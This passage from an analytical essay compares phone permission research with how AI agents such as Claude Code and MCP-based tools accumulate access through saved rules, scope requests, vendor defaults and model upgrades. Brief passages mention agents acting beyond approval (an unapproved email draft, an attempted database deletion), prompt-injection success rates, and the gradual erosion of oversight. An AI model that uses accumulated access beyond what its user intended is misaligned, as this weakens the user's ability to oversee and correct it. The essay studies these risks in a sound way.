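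At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions, told them what the app had accessed, and asked whether they would have blocked it, given the choice. Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one access, and together they would have blocked 149 of 423, or 35%. In about half of those 149 cases they thought the app didn't need the data to work, and in about a third they considered the data too private. They would have blocked 43% of accesses by apps they couldn't see or hear, compared with 29% of accesses by apps they could.

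In the terms of the previous section, these people accepted on day one and refused when they learned what they had agreed to. But the researchers chose the cases to cover many combinations of app and permission, so the 35% is a share of a varied sample and not of everything the apps did. Blocking an app in a survey also has no consequences for the user. Wijesekera and colleagues mention an earlier tool that withheld data from apps or fed them false data, and it broke a third of the apps its makers tested. People would probably reverse some of the 149 refusals if they found that, for example, their weather app no longer had their location.

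### Growth through updates

Popular Android apps have tended to add permissions over time. *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) compared 1,703 versions of 237 popular apps, each with a history of at least three years. The apps added permissions 857 times and dropped them 183 times, a net gain of almost three per app. New features in Android itself explained fewer than 2% of the additions. About two thirds of the increases included at least one *dangerous* permission, Google's term for one that reaches personal data or sensitive phone functions and needs the user's approval. The study also found that 44.8% of the apps became or remained "overprivileged", meaning they requested permissions their code never used.

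Wei and colleagues kept only apps that had released a new version every year from 2009 to 2012, so their sample leaves out the many apps that developers abandon. Taylor and Martinovic (2017), in *To Update or Not to Update*, followed a much broader set of 380,843 apps that stayed in Google's store from October 2014 to September 2016, and counted only dangerous permissions. Growth was far slower, with apps that had more than a million downloads going from an average of 3.40 dangerous permissions to 3.58. Taylor and Martinovic cite an estimate that the average person uses about 26 apps a month. If all 26 were that popular, they would have gained about five dangerous permissions in total over the two years.

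In any one quarter, about 97% of the apps had the same number of dangerous permissions as three months earlier. The table shows how the rest changed.

| Three months to | Apps with more dangerous permissions | Apps with fewer |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | 2.15% | 1.04% |
| September 2015 | 2.67% | 1.26% |
| December 2015 | 1.86% | 1.45% |
| March 2016 | 1.34% | 1.51% |
| June 2016 | 2.03% | 1.47% |
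| September 2016 | 1.15% | 1.77% |

Taylor and Martinovic conclude that apps are becoming more "permission-hungry", which is true of the two years as a whole, but in two of the last three quarters more apps lost permissions than gained them. Some of the changes were probably accidental. Among apps with fewer than a thousand downloads, the permission to write to the calendar was both the most often added and the most often removed. Taylor and Martinovic suspect that inexperienced developers were switching features on and off in kits that generate apps automatically.

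An earlier paper by Taylor and Martinovic (2016) found that 13.8% of updated apps asked for additional dangerous permissions every three months, compared with an average of 1.87% of apps in the later paper. Most of the gap arises because the 13.8% is a share of updated apps only, and most apps had no update in a given quarter. It amounted to about 30,000 apps, or about 1.9% of the more than 1.6 million in the store at the time. The higher figure may be closer to what users experience, since people mostly use apps that are still maintained.

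Taylor and Martinovic found that free apps were more likely than paid ones to add dangerous permissions, and popular apps more likely than unpopular ones. They tested 20,000 apps, enough for even a small difference to be statistically significant, so the size of these differences isn't clear. Free apps usually earn money from advertising, and the advertising code inside an app can use any permission the app has. A user who shares her location with a free game may therefore also be sharing it with an advertising company.

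*How do Apps Evolve in Their Permission Requests?* (Calciati, 2017) examined more than 14,000 releases of 227 apps and found that apps tended to request more permissions over time, many of them beyond what the app needed at first. Under Android's old permission system, an update that added a dangerous permission could not install until the user approved it. Most developers therefore got into the habit of requesting extra permissions in the first release, so that later versions could use them without asking again (Calciati, Kuznetsov et al., 2020, *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps*).

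Developers who could choose between one long request and a series of smaller ones often chose the long one. That doesn't prove that asking in steps would have got them less access. They also had to support users who refused an update and stayed on an old version, which was a good reason to avoid asking twice even if nearly everyone would have agreed.

A user who refused an update kept the old version of the app but went without whatever the update repaired. This left her worse off than the user in the previous section's proof, who could say no and keep what she had. Wei, Taylor, Calciati and their co-authors counted the permissions apps requested. Their studies are evidence that apps sought more access over time, but they don't show how many people refused or how willing users were to grant it.

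### New permissions without a new prompt

Android 6 introduced *permission groups* along with separate prompts, and these groups still let apps gain permissions silently. Google grouped the dangerous permissions by function, such as contacts, text messages and phone calls, so that users wouldn't face a prompt for each one. The system asked about a whole group, and once a user had granted any permission in it, the app could obtain the others in a later update without another prompt.

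Calciati and colleagues demonstrated this with a real app, BirthDayDroid, which reads users' contacts to remind them of birthdays. They wrote an update that also requested permission to see which accounts were on the phone, such as Facebook or Google. That permission was in the same group as reading contacts, so Android granted it automatically. The updated app then sent the list of accounts to the researchers' server. A user with automatic updates would have had no reason to notice.

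Other groups combined permissions that differ much more. An app that could receive text messages could get permission to send them. An app that knew the user's approximate location could get the exact one. In Android 6 and 7, an app with permission to read the phone's status, which many apps used just to identify the device, could also get permission to make calls and read the call history.

If Android's permission groups had applied to the assistant from the earlier example, its third request might never have appeared. Reading and sending email would have been in the same "email" group, so allowing the first would also have allowed the second. The user would have seen fewer prompts and granted more access, including the combination that Willison warns about.

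Calciati and colleagues looked for this pattern in 2,865,553 app releases by comparing each app's permissions with those in its previous release. In an app store they consider representative, about 17% of apps had at some point requested a dangerous permission that Android would grant automatically. The apps' code used 56% of these permissions, but most of the apps' descriptions didn't explain why. The researchers inspected some of the most suspicious cases by hand and found apps sending out exact locations, contact lists and call histories.

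The 17% is based on what apps requested, so it doesn't directly measure how many people were affected. The method assumes that users had granted the earlier permission in the group, and some surely hadn't. It also doesn't distinguish harmless additions from abusive ones. For example, an app that can already read a calendar and now requests permission to add events is usually doing what its user wants.

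Google later narrowed some permission groups. Android 9 gave call logs their own group, and in October 2018 Google announced that an app in its store could use the permissions for text messages and call logs only if the user had made it the default app for messages, calls or voice assistance. These changes addressed the worst groups, but a single approval could still grant several permissions.

An app's behaviour can change even when its list of permissions doesn't. *Bug Fixes, Improvements, ..., and Privacy Leaks* tracked the network traffic of 512 popular Android apps through 7,665 releases over eight years, and most of the apps collected more personally identifiable information over time. A program that has used only part of the access it was granted can later use more of it. For example, an app that could always read the phone's identifier can start sending it to a new advertiser without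 requesting anything.

### What a prompt at the moment of use can show

A permission prompt that appears during a task lets the user see a reason for the request, which the list shown at installation couldn't do. Wijesekera and colleagues examined whether one answer to such a prompt would be a good guide to the user's later wishes. When the same person judged two accesses by the same app to the same kind of data, the two answers agreed only 51.3% of the time.

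That agreement is no better than chance. If people block 35% of accesses and each answer is independent of the last, two answers will agree about 54.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). Agreement rose to 83.5% when the user could see the app during both accesses or during neither. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences in whether the app was visible. Android's prompts at the time didn't make that distinction, so a user who let a map app find her location while she was looking at it also let it do so in the background.

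Asking every time would have been impractical, because apps in the study requested the 12 sensitive permissions an average of 213 times an hour per person. Wijesekera and colleagues calculated that prompting only for each new combination of app, permission and visibility would have produced about 34 prompts per person in the first week, and they expected far fewer after that.

For *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people who used Android 6 or later and asked them for their reasons immediately after they granted or denied a request. This avoids a weakness of Felt's survey, which relied on people remembering an installation they had probably paid no attention to. Women denied requests twice as often as men, so at least some decisions depended on the person as well as the prompt.

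The reason an app gives for a request can also affect whether people grant it. Apple lets developers add a sentence explaining the request to an iPhone's permission prompt, and Wijesekera and colleagues cite research in which people granted requests more often when the prompt included one. If self-perception theory is right, though, granting a well-explained request should do less to make people grant later ones. The two effects could cancel out over a series of prompts, or the first could easily outweigh the second.

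### Location in stages

Phone companies now require apps to request location access in steps, and there is a good reason to treat location differently from other permissions. In the study by Wijesekera and colleagues, apps obtained a person's location data an average of 4,639 times a day, and 3,881 of those times (84%) the app was out of sight. A single yes to "location" covered access both while the app was visible and while it wasn't, and people feel very differently about the two.

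In Android 10, Google added a separate permission for using location in the background. Apps built for Android 11 must ask for location while in use before they can ask for access all the time. If an app asks for both together, Android ignores the request and grants neither. Users can't grant constant access from an ordinary prompt and have to choose it in the phone's settings. Since Android 12, they can also grant only their approximate location when an app asks for the precise one, and the app needs their approval again to get precise location. Under the permission groups of Android 6, moving from approximate to precise location required no prompt.

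Since iOS 13, when an app requests constant access to a user's location, iOS first offers to allow access once, allow it while the app is in use, or deny it. If the user allows access while the app is in use, iOS doesn't ask about constant access until the app tries to use their location in the background. It also periodically reminds users when an app has been using their location in the background, and shows a map of the places the app recorded.

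Judged only by the order of its requests, this is a foot-in-the-door sequence in which the second request continues the first, the kind that showed the largest gains in Burger's review. Apple's delay also avoids the problem of the same requester immediately asking for more. If the compliance experiments apply to phones, a rule meant to protect users might make some of them more willing to grant constant access than if they had been asked for it directly.

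Other features of the rule work in the opposite direction. The user can refuse constant access and still have a working map. On Android, she has to open the settings to grant it, which discourages people who don't care much either way. On the iPhone, the request for constant access comes after the app has shown how it would use background access, so a yes may reflect what she has learned. The rule could raise or lower the share of users who grant constant access, and finding out which would require a comparison with phones that asked for it directly.

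The more useful lesson for AI agents may be that phone companies divided access to one kind of data by whether the user is present. The same distinction accounted for most of the disagreement between people's earlier and later answers. An agent's permission prompt could make this division too. A user may well want to let an assistant read her email while she is asking it a question but not all night, even though the assistant has the same access to the mailbox in both cases.

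### People who stop reading

Google put the permission list at installation partly to avoid habituation, since its designers argued that too many prompts would teach people to press OK on anything. Felt and colleagues found that most people dismissed the installation list too. Android displayed a permission warning for about 90% of apps. Of the ten people who knew about the list but didn't look at it, three volunteered that they used to read it. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location, until so many did that she stopped minding.

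These are recollections from a handful of people, and nobody followed them over time to see whether their attention fell. The survey offers a little more evidence, because people who had owned an Android phone for longer did no better on the quiz than newcomers. If repeated prompts taught people what permissions mean, the experienced users should have scored higher. The comparison is imperfect, since early buyers may differ from late buyers, but it counts against the idea that users learn to judge requests simply by answering many of them.

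Losing interest in warnings may also be reasonable. Suppose 1 app in 100 is harmful and 90 in 100 trigger a warning, including every harmful one. A warning then raises the chance that an app is harmful from 1% to about 1.1%, so someone who ignores it loses almost no information. Felt and colleagues suspected something similar. Vague headings such as "Personal information" led people to think apps were getting more access than they were, and people who believe every app gets dangerous privileges have little reason to read another warning. The researchers recommended hiding warnings about permissions with no clear risk, so that the remaining ones would be informative.

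Unlike the foot-in-the-door effect, habituation grows with every prompt a person sees, whichever app shows it and whatever she answers. Someone who has turned down twenty requests from other apps has had plenty of chance to become habituated, but she hasn't agreed to a first request from any of them.

Habituation can also lead people to refuse. Someone who has learned to press "Don't allow" without reading is as inattentive as someone who always allows, and she will refuse access she would have found useful. So a high approval rate isn't a measure of habituation. Better signs are that the person spends less time on each prompt, can't recall afterwards what it requested, and answers strange requests the same way as familiar ones.

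By that last test, people in the phone studies still gave requests some thought. Wijesekera and colleagues found that people were less likely to want to block access they expected, and the difference between women and men in the study by Bonné and colleagues is hard to explain if everyone was pressing the same button by reflex. However, both studies may have made people think more than usual. Participants in the first answered a researcher's questions in a quiet room. The second asked people for reasons just after they decided, which may have led them to read the next prompt more carefully.

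Taylor and Martinovic also raise the concern that popular apps add permissions more often than others, so the most widely used apps may be conditioning people to accept new requests. If so, even a well-behaved app can make users less careful with other companies' apps. Users may likewise respond to an AI agent's first request out of habits formed by years of phone prompts.

### Separating the order from everything else

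The switch to Android 6 is a poor natural experiment on asking for permissions all at once versus in steps, because it changed several things together. It changed when users were asked and how many requests they saw, and it let them deny an app the camera and still use the app. Afterwards, people might have granted less access because they could refuse without losing the app, or more because they could see the reason for each request, even if asking in steps had no effect.

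Google gave developers three years to adopt the new way of asking, but comparing apps that switched early with apps that switched late doesn't solve the problem either, because developers chose when to switch. An app that earned money from users' data had more reason to wait than a flashlight app that needed no data, so the comparison would partly be between two kinds of business.

A larger sample wouldn't help by itself. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days, more than ten times as many people as Bonné and colleagues followed. A sample that size can reveal small differences between kinds of request, but in everyday use the order of prompts depends on what each person does. A messaging app asks for the microphone when someone tries to record something, so the people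 who get that request early are the ones who want to record. If they also grant other permissions more readily, that may be because they like the app rather than because they already granted microphone access.

The findings on growth through updates are even further from testing whether the order of requests matters, since they describe only what developers requested. Everyone in Felt's study saw the same kind of list, so the results show how often people notice a single request, but not whether they would notice several smaller ones more often. The 51.3% agreement between earlier and later answers compares two decisions by the same person, but each participant made both in one sitting after the week was over, and neither answer gave an app any access.

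The experiment in *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* varied when an app requested permission, though it measured what people expected and not what they granted. It investigated whether actions such as pressing a button could count as evidence that a user had authorised an app to use a resource. When an app requested permission as it started, people were more likely to expect it to use the resource, both while they were interacting with the app and in the background. Seeing the app use the resource once, in response to something they had done, didn't lead them to expect later background use.

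Incremental authorization also has a drawback unrelated to persuasion. Asking for access in the middle of a task makes the reason for the request clear, but it may also make the grant look smaller than it is. A user who lets an assistant into her mailbox to find one invitation understands that search, but she may not imagine the assistant reading her mail while she sleeps.

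## How AI agents come to hold more access

On a phone, Apple or Google designs the permission prompts, and every app has to use them. AI agents have no common system like this. Each agent's maker writes its own prompts and decides what an answer covers, and the services the agent connects to add their own consent pages. As a result, "allow" may cover a single action in one product and every later session in another.

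### What one approval covers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a programmer's own computer. In Manual mode, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In Anthropic's example, the agent asks to test a program with the command `npm test`, and the programmer has four possible answers.

| Answer | What it allows | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
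| Yes | This command | Once |
| Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test * | Any command that starts with "npm test" | Every later session in the same project |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | Most actions, after an automatic check | The rest of the session |
| No | Nothing | – |

The second answer creates a standing permission. Someone who only wants the tests to run has to decide, in the middle of her work, whether to allow every future version of the command. If the agent has chained several commands together, one click can create up to five of these permissions. Approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

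Claude Code offers to save an approval for future use only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. A user can still read the whole rule without realising what it permits. For example, Anthropic warns that a rule allowing `devbox run *` would also approve `devbox run rm -rf .`, a command to delete the current folder, because devbox runs other programs.

Chatbots reach mailboxes and file stores through connectors, which usually rely on OAuth. Michael and Roesner connected chatbots to a Gmail account they had opened for testing and asked them to draft and send email under each available setting. Claude had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote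 web browser, had no permission settings. It did things without asking that chat mode had to ask about, such as opening Gmail, so a user who switched to agent mode would have lost the protection of chat mode's prompts.

Claude's "Needs approval" setting was also less strict than its name suggests. Michael and Roesner reproduced the unapproved email draft described earlier at least three times in June and July 2026. They found no way to turn this behaviour off except by removing the chatbot's access to the tool.

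Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic papers. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those allow changes only between sessions. Two other systems update their rules when a user allows or denies an action, and give her no way to prevent or undo the update. Allowing one action in such a system can create a rule for all similar ones, though nobody asked her about that rule. Commercial agents mostly let users edit their permission settings. As mentioned earlier, Claude Cowork did not for folders, even though its prompt implies that starting a new task ends the agent's permission to delete files.

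### Scopes that an agent adds later

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Its rules on access are in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which dates from 28 July and was still the current version in September, according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026). They include a procedure for incremental authorization, called step-up authorization. For a file service, it might work like this:

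1. The agent contacts the service for the first time. The service refuses and names the scope the agent needs, `files:read`.
2. The agent opens the service's consent page in the user's browser. She approves, and the agent receives a token, a digital pass that it presents with every later request.
3. Later in the task, the agent tries to save a file. The service refuses again, because the token doesn't include `files:write`.
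4. The agent adds `files:write` to the scopes it has already requested and sends the user back to the consent page with the combined list.
5. If she approves, the agent gets a new token and tries again.

The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, explains that OAuth usually assumes short interactions, whereas an agent's task may run for a long time and need more privileges as new information turns up. The agent combines the lists in step 4 because if it asked only for `files:write`, the new token might let it save files but no longer read them.

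Combining the lists can also help users see how much access they are granting in total. A phone prompt shows only the new permission, but this request contains every permission the agent is seeking from the service, old and new. If the consent page displays the whole list, the user decides on all of it each time it grows, which is closer to an all-at-once request than to the usual series of small ones.

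Two features of the Model Context Protocol limit this benefit. It leaves the design of the consent page to others, so the page may not show the whole list of permissions clearly. Each token also works for only one service, so a user who connects her calendar, mailbox and bank separately gets three lists and no combined one. Dangerous combinations, such as reading private mail and sending data out, can therefore build up across services without appearing on any one page.

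The combined list may even include a scope the user has refused. Step 4 starts from the scopes the agent has *requested* before, so if she unticked one on the first consent page, the agent could ask for it again along with the new one. Another passage in the same document mentions only scopes she has already *granted*, so this may be unintended, but developers who follow the procedure as written would still build agents that ask again.

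The procedure doesn't remove a scope when the task that needed it ends, so the list can only grow. Agents may also request a refresh token, which lets them replace an expired token without asking the user again, although the service can decline to issue one. WorkOS, which sells login and authorization software, describes an agent that tries to delete a company's live database with a permission its user granted three hours earlier. The protocol allows the request because the scope is sufficient and the service has no standard way to require a person to confirm she is still there.

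The service determines how small the first request is. If it doesn't name a scope when it first refuses the agent, the agent requests every scope on the service's published list. That list should contain only the minimum for basic use, but if a service publishes all its scopes, the agent would request all of them at the first step. Services should also name at once all the scopes an operation needs, so that the user doesn't have to go through the consent page several times.

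Agent tools don't always let users add permissions as they are needed. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a bug report from February 2026, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes an agent that needed another permission, or scope. Cursor reported an error but offered no way to add the scope, so the user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. This is one person's experience with one version, but anyone who has had to do this has a good reason to approve everything the next time.

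### Who starts each step

An agent's access can grow because the agent asks for something it needs for a task, because its vendor promotes a wider feature, or because the user loosens a setting without being asked. Only the first two can produce a foot-in-the-door effect, since the third involves no request.

In the file service example, an agent asks for more access to finish a task. It can't save the file without the new scope, so the request continues work the user has already approved. In Burger's review, a first request helped most in this situation. In products like Claude Code, the model attempts an action, and the software around it stops the action and displays choices that Anthropic has designed, so the model doesn't write the prompt.

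Auto mode in Claude Code is an example of a vendor widening an agent's autonomy. In this mode, a second AI model called a classifier checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. According to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic introduced it on 24 March 2026 as an experimental feature that customers on its Team plan could turn on. It became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on three paid plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, less than five months after the launch. Anthropic later made it the default for Claude Code users on every plan, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

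People who had never chosen a mode got a notice that their new sessions would start in auto mode. Some people who had chosen a different mode were asked once whether to switch, and declining left their setting unchanged. Only the question was a request in the foot-in-the-door sense, because the notice gave users nothing to agree to. Users who got the notice could switch back, but if they did nothing, their agents gained autonomy.

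The vendor can also attach a request for broader access to the agent's request for approval. The third answer in the table lets a programmer who only wants to run her tests approve them and switch to auto mode with one keystroke. When the agent proposes a plan for a larger job, one way to accept it is "Yes, and use auto mode". These offers make the larger grant an easy way to say yes to the smaller request when the user wants the agent to get on with its work. They aren't a foot-in-the-door sequence, since the two requests arrive together.

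Users also loosen settings on their own. A programmer tired of approval prompts can edit Claude Code's settings to allow every command that starts with `python`, which lets the agent run any Python program without asking. She can also start it in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing some commands in advance, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks.

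Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command outright and another 43% have rules, like the one for Python, that have much the same effect. It is unclear from the announcement whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who writes a rule lets the agent run any code, and if they are shares of rule writers, about half do.

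Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a command. This figure combines two of the drivers, because the agent triggers the prompt that offers "don't ask again", while users turn on the mode that skips checks themselves. A company's records of what its users allow can't show how much of the total came from agents' requests unless they also record who started each step. Anthropic published these figures to argue for its new default, so it had a reason to stress how lax its users' settings were.

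Auto mode widens permissions for some users and narrows them for others. A user who had approved each command now approves far fewer, while one who had allowed everything gains an automatic check that blocks, among other things, sending private data to outside addresses and destroying files that existed before the session. The mode also suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as a blanket rule for Python, and restores them when the user leaves it. The number of people using auto mode is therefore a poor measure of whether their agents can do more than they could a month earlier.

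### Growth that nobody requests

An agent can also come to hold more access without it or its maker asking, most simply when a grant outlasts its purpose. *Lingering Authority* (2026) uses its title phrase for access that a coding agent keeps after the part of the task that justified it has ended. Revoking the access doesn't remove names the agent has already seen from its conversation history.

People and programs were accumulating permissions at work long before AI agents. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) attributes this to new permissions being easier to grant than old ones are to revoke. In a breach at Microsoft, attackers first got into an old test account. They could do great damage because the account still had the extensive privileges it had gained over the years.

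1Password, which makes software for storing passwords and other credentials, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American companies in May and June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 40% of the developers give agents persistent access to systems and secrets, which 1Password defines as access that nobody revokes when a task ends. Agents reach unapproved data at about four in ten organisations, and across the survey they accessed roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved.

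These figures come from 1Password, which is building a product that would record who authorised each credential an agent uses. The estimate that agents reach twice as much data as approved is also hard to check, because measuring it would take good records, and one respondent described their company's records for accounts like these as "basically nonexistent". The 40% figure is more credible, since developers know what they grant, but it doesn't measure growth in access. Some developers may have granted all of the access at the start and left it in place.

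A second route is delegation. An agent with a large job can start sub-agents, which are copies or smaller agents that each do part of the work. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier reviews the task before a sub-agent starts, and the sub-agent is then subject to the same rules as the agent that started it. Claude Code ignores any different mode the user wrote into the sub-agent's own description, even a stricter one. A user who allowed one agent to run a command has therefore allowed all its sub-agents to run it too. The sub-agents can't take new kinds of action, but many can act at once, which makes it harder for the user to follow what they do.

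Users can also lose limits they have set. In Claude Code's auto mode, a user can tell the agent "don't push", meaning that it shouldn't upload code to a shared repository, and the classifier will block attempts to do so. But Claude Code doesn't save this instruction as a rule. The classifier finds it by re-reading the conversation, so the limit may disappear if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message. The user isn't asked to approve the change and may never notice it. Anthropic recommends writing a formal rule for any limit that has to hold.

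A company can also share Claude Code's permission settings along with its code, so a new employee's agent may start with permissions her colleagues chose for her. Claude Code ignores shared settings that would turn on auto mode or skip the permission checks, so her colleagues can't give her agent the largest increases in autonomy this way.

### The same permission with a better model

A standing permission usually covers a program, and the model inside the program can change. For example, Claude Code saves command rules as patterns such as `npm test *` that don't name a model, so they still apply after the user switches to a more capable one. The agent may then be able to do much more with the same permissions.

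METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes. METR lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). Even if the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5 and none to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 256 minutes, more than four times as long.

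Suppose a programmer allowed all Python commands while using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and kept the rule when she moved to Opus 4.5. She had judged the risk of an agent that could finish about half of the one-hour tasks it tried, but the rule now covers an agent that can finish about half of the tasks that take four hours or more. The newer agent could carry a mistaken plan much further before she checked on it.

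The change could also make her safer. The time horizon measures what a model can achieve, not how much harm it does, and a better model may make fewer mistakes and be harder to fool. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from the company Trajectory Labs, attacks hidden in the content the agent read succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, even in the mode that skips checks. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for its older models, so the tests don't show how much of this was improvement. Whether or not the new model is safer, the programmer made her decision about a model she no longer uses.

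Anthropic offers auto mode only with newer models, which excludes Opus 4.5. A company can defend letting only its better models act with less supervision, but this also means that a user's agent may gain ability and autonomy in the same update.

### Can an obedient agent end up with too much power?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually and irreversibly lose influence over economies, cultures and governments, even if no AI system plots against anyone. In their account, economies, cultures and governments serve people because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because all three depend on human labour and thinking. If AI takes over most of that work, the dependence disappears and deliberate steering becomes weaker too. They therefore consider it "not sufficient" to make each AI system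 do what its designers intend.

The original argument is about whole societies, and applying it to a single user's permissions extends it. An agent could do only what its user wants at each step and ask for more permissions only when a task requires them. Even if she agreed to every request, the agent might end up with a combination of access, autonomy and account privileges that she never chose to give as a whole.

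Taken literally, this is true, as the assistant with the five requests shows. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with actions. It defines *semantic privilege escalation* as a sequence of individually authorised actions whose combined effect goes beyond what the authorisation was meant to cover.

A user who grants an agent permissions one at a time may never have decided to grant them all. This matters only if she would refuse the total or can't easily take it back. Someone who has subscribed to ten magazines one at a time never decided to have ten, but she may be perfectly happy with them.

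One objection is that an agent that led its user to grant so much access wouldn't be following her wishes. She presumably doesn't want to be exposed to risks she hasn't considered, so a good assistant would point out what access it already has before asking for more. This objection is strong when the agent's own requests cause the growth, but not when the vendor changes a default, a saved rule passes to a new model, or a colleague's settings arrive with a project. A considerate agent could decline to use the extra access, but the next model, or an attacker who misled the agent, could still use it.

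The proof given earlier also supports this, since requests can leave a user worse off than granting nothing only if one of its conditions fails, for example because she loses track of the total. Experiments would have to measure how often that happens. Access that grows without a request can leave her worse off without any such failure, because she never gets the chance to compare the new total with the old one. The claim is therefore strongest for this kind of growth, where the foot-in-the-door effect plays no part.

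The comparison with Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weaker on whether the user can take the power back. They fear an effectively permanent loss, whereas a person can usually disconnect her assistant in a few minutes. What she loses in the meantime is closer to the dependence on people that they describe. An agent that has to ask depends on her, because its work stops when she doesn't answer. Once it can act without asking, she has to notice a problem and intervene. She has the same formal control, but using it now takes effort.

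Companies may find it harder to return to stricter oversight once they have relaxed it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that delegate more to AI. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than others. Auto mode may not have caused the difference, because the people who adopted it may already have been more productive. But a manager who credits auto mode will hesitate to restore the permission prompts, even if no one ever decided that the agents should have all the access they now have.

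The claim about users also rests on fewer assumptions than the claim about societies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An agent's permissions can pile up without further progress if people grant access more readily than they withdraw it. Evidence of permission creep therefore does little to support the claim about societies. Millions of people could have assistants with too much access and still earn wages, vote and buy things, which is how people keep their influence, according to Kulveit and colleagues.

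## What users approve, and whether it is earned trust

Experienced Claude Code users let it work without asking for approval more often than newer users do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. These figures come from records of people working on their own projects, not from what they told a researcher.

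More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of *turns*, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping. Anthropic attributes the difference to a change in how people supervise. Newcomers check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic interprets the gradual growth in auto-approve as accumulating trust, but adds that part of it may come from people adjusting the product to suit them, since Claude Code required approval for each action by default.

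The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of watchfulness than it seems, because people on auto-approve have to interrupt the agent to stop it, while people who approve every action can refuse a prompt. Suppose experience changes only how often people use auto-approve, and sessions have the same number of turns with or without it. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns on auto-approve and 1% otherwise. That is a very large gap, so the switch to auto-approve probably doesn't explain the whole increase, but it could explain a good part of it. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

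Not every interruption is a check on the agent, either. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group, 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had the help they needed.

The comparison is also between different people. It covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it 152 days later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Most newcomers surely use a coding tool less than that, which makes the people with 750 sessions an unusual minority.

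An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20 of 100 new users are hands-off and use auto-approve in 60% of their sessions, while the other 80 are careful and use it in 10%. The average is 20%. If 6 of the hands-off users and 4 of the careful ones go on to reach 750 sessions, the average among these ten is 40%, although nobody has changed their habits. Hands-off users would have to be six times as likely as careful ones to reach 750 sessions, which is a large difference but not an absurd one. A programmer who runs several agents at once can hardly answer prompts from all of them, so auto-approve may make five sessions a day possible.

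### Five explanations and their predictions

Experienced users may approve more for at least five reasons. The foot-in-the-door effect or habituation may be influencing them, or they may have learned that the agent is reliable. The average may also rise because heavier users stay and lighter ones leave, as in the example of the 100 newcomers. Finally, people may change the settings to what they would have preferred from the start once they find out how.

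All five explanations predict that experienced users will auto-approve more, but they differ on what happens when the agent makes a mistake or asks for something risky, how long people spend on a prompt, and how an individual user changes over time.

| Explanation | After a mistake by the agent | Risky requests | Time spent on a prompt | Change within one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door effect | Little change, since she has still said yes before | More agreement, most of all if they continue the task | No clear change | More agreement after a first yes, even if the agent has done nothing yet |
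| Learning that the agent is reliable | Less agreement | More agreement only for work like what it has done well | Shorter for familiar requests only | Agreement rises with good results and falls with bad ones |
| Habituation | Little change | Pass as easily as safe ones | Shorter for every request, even strange ones | Less attention as prompts pile up |
| Heavier users staying | Each user reacts as she always did | Each user decides as she always did | No change | None |
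| Settings changed to taste | Little change | Depends on what she has always preferred | None once the prompts are off | One jump, then level |

These predictions are simplified. A bad enough mistake would make a habituated user pay attention again too, and several of the explanations can apply to the same person. Still, the predictions indicate which evidence to look for, and Anthropic's curve contains little of it. Even its gradual slope isn't evidence against the explanation that users change settings to suit their preferences, because the average would also be smooth if many users each made one jump at a different time.

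### Approval rates and attention

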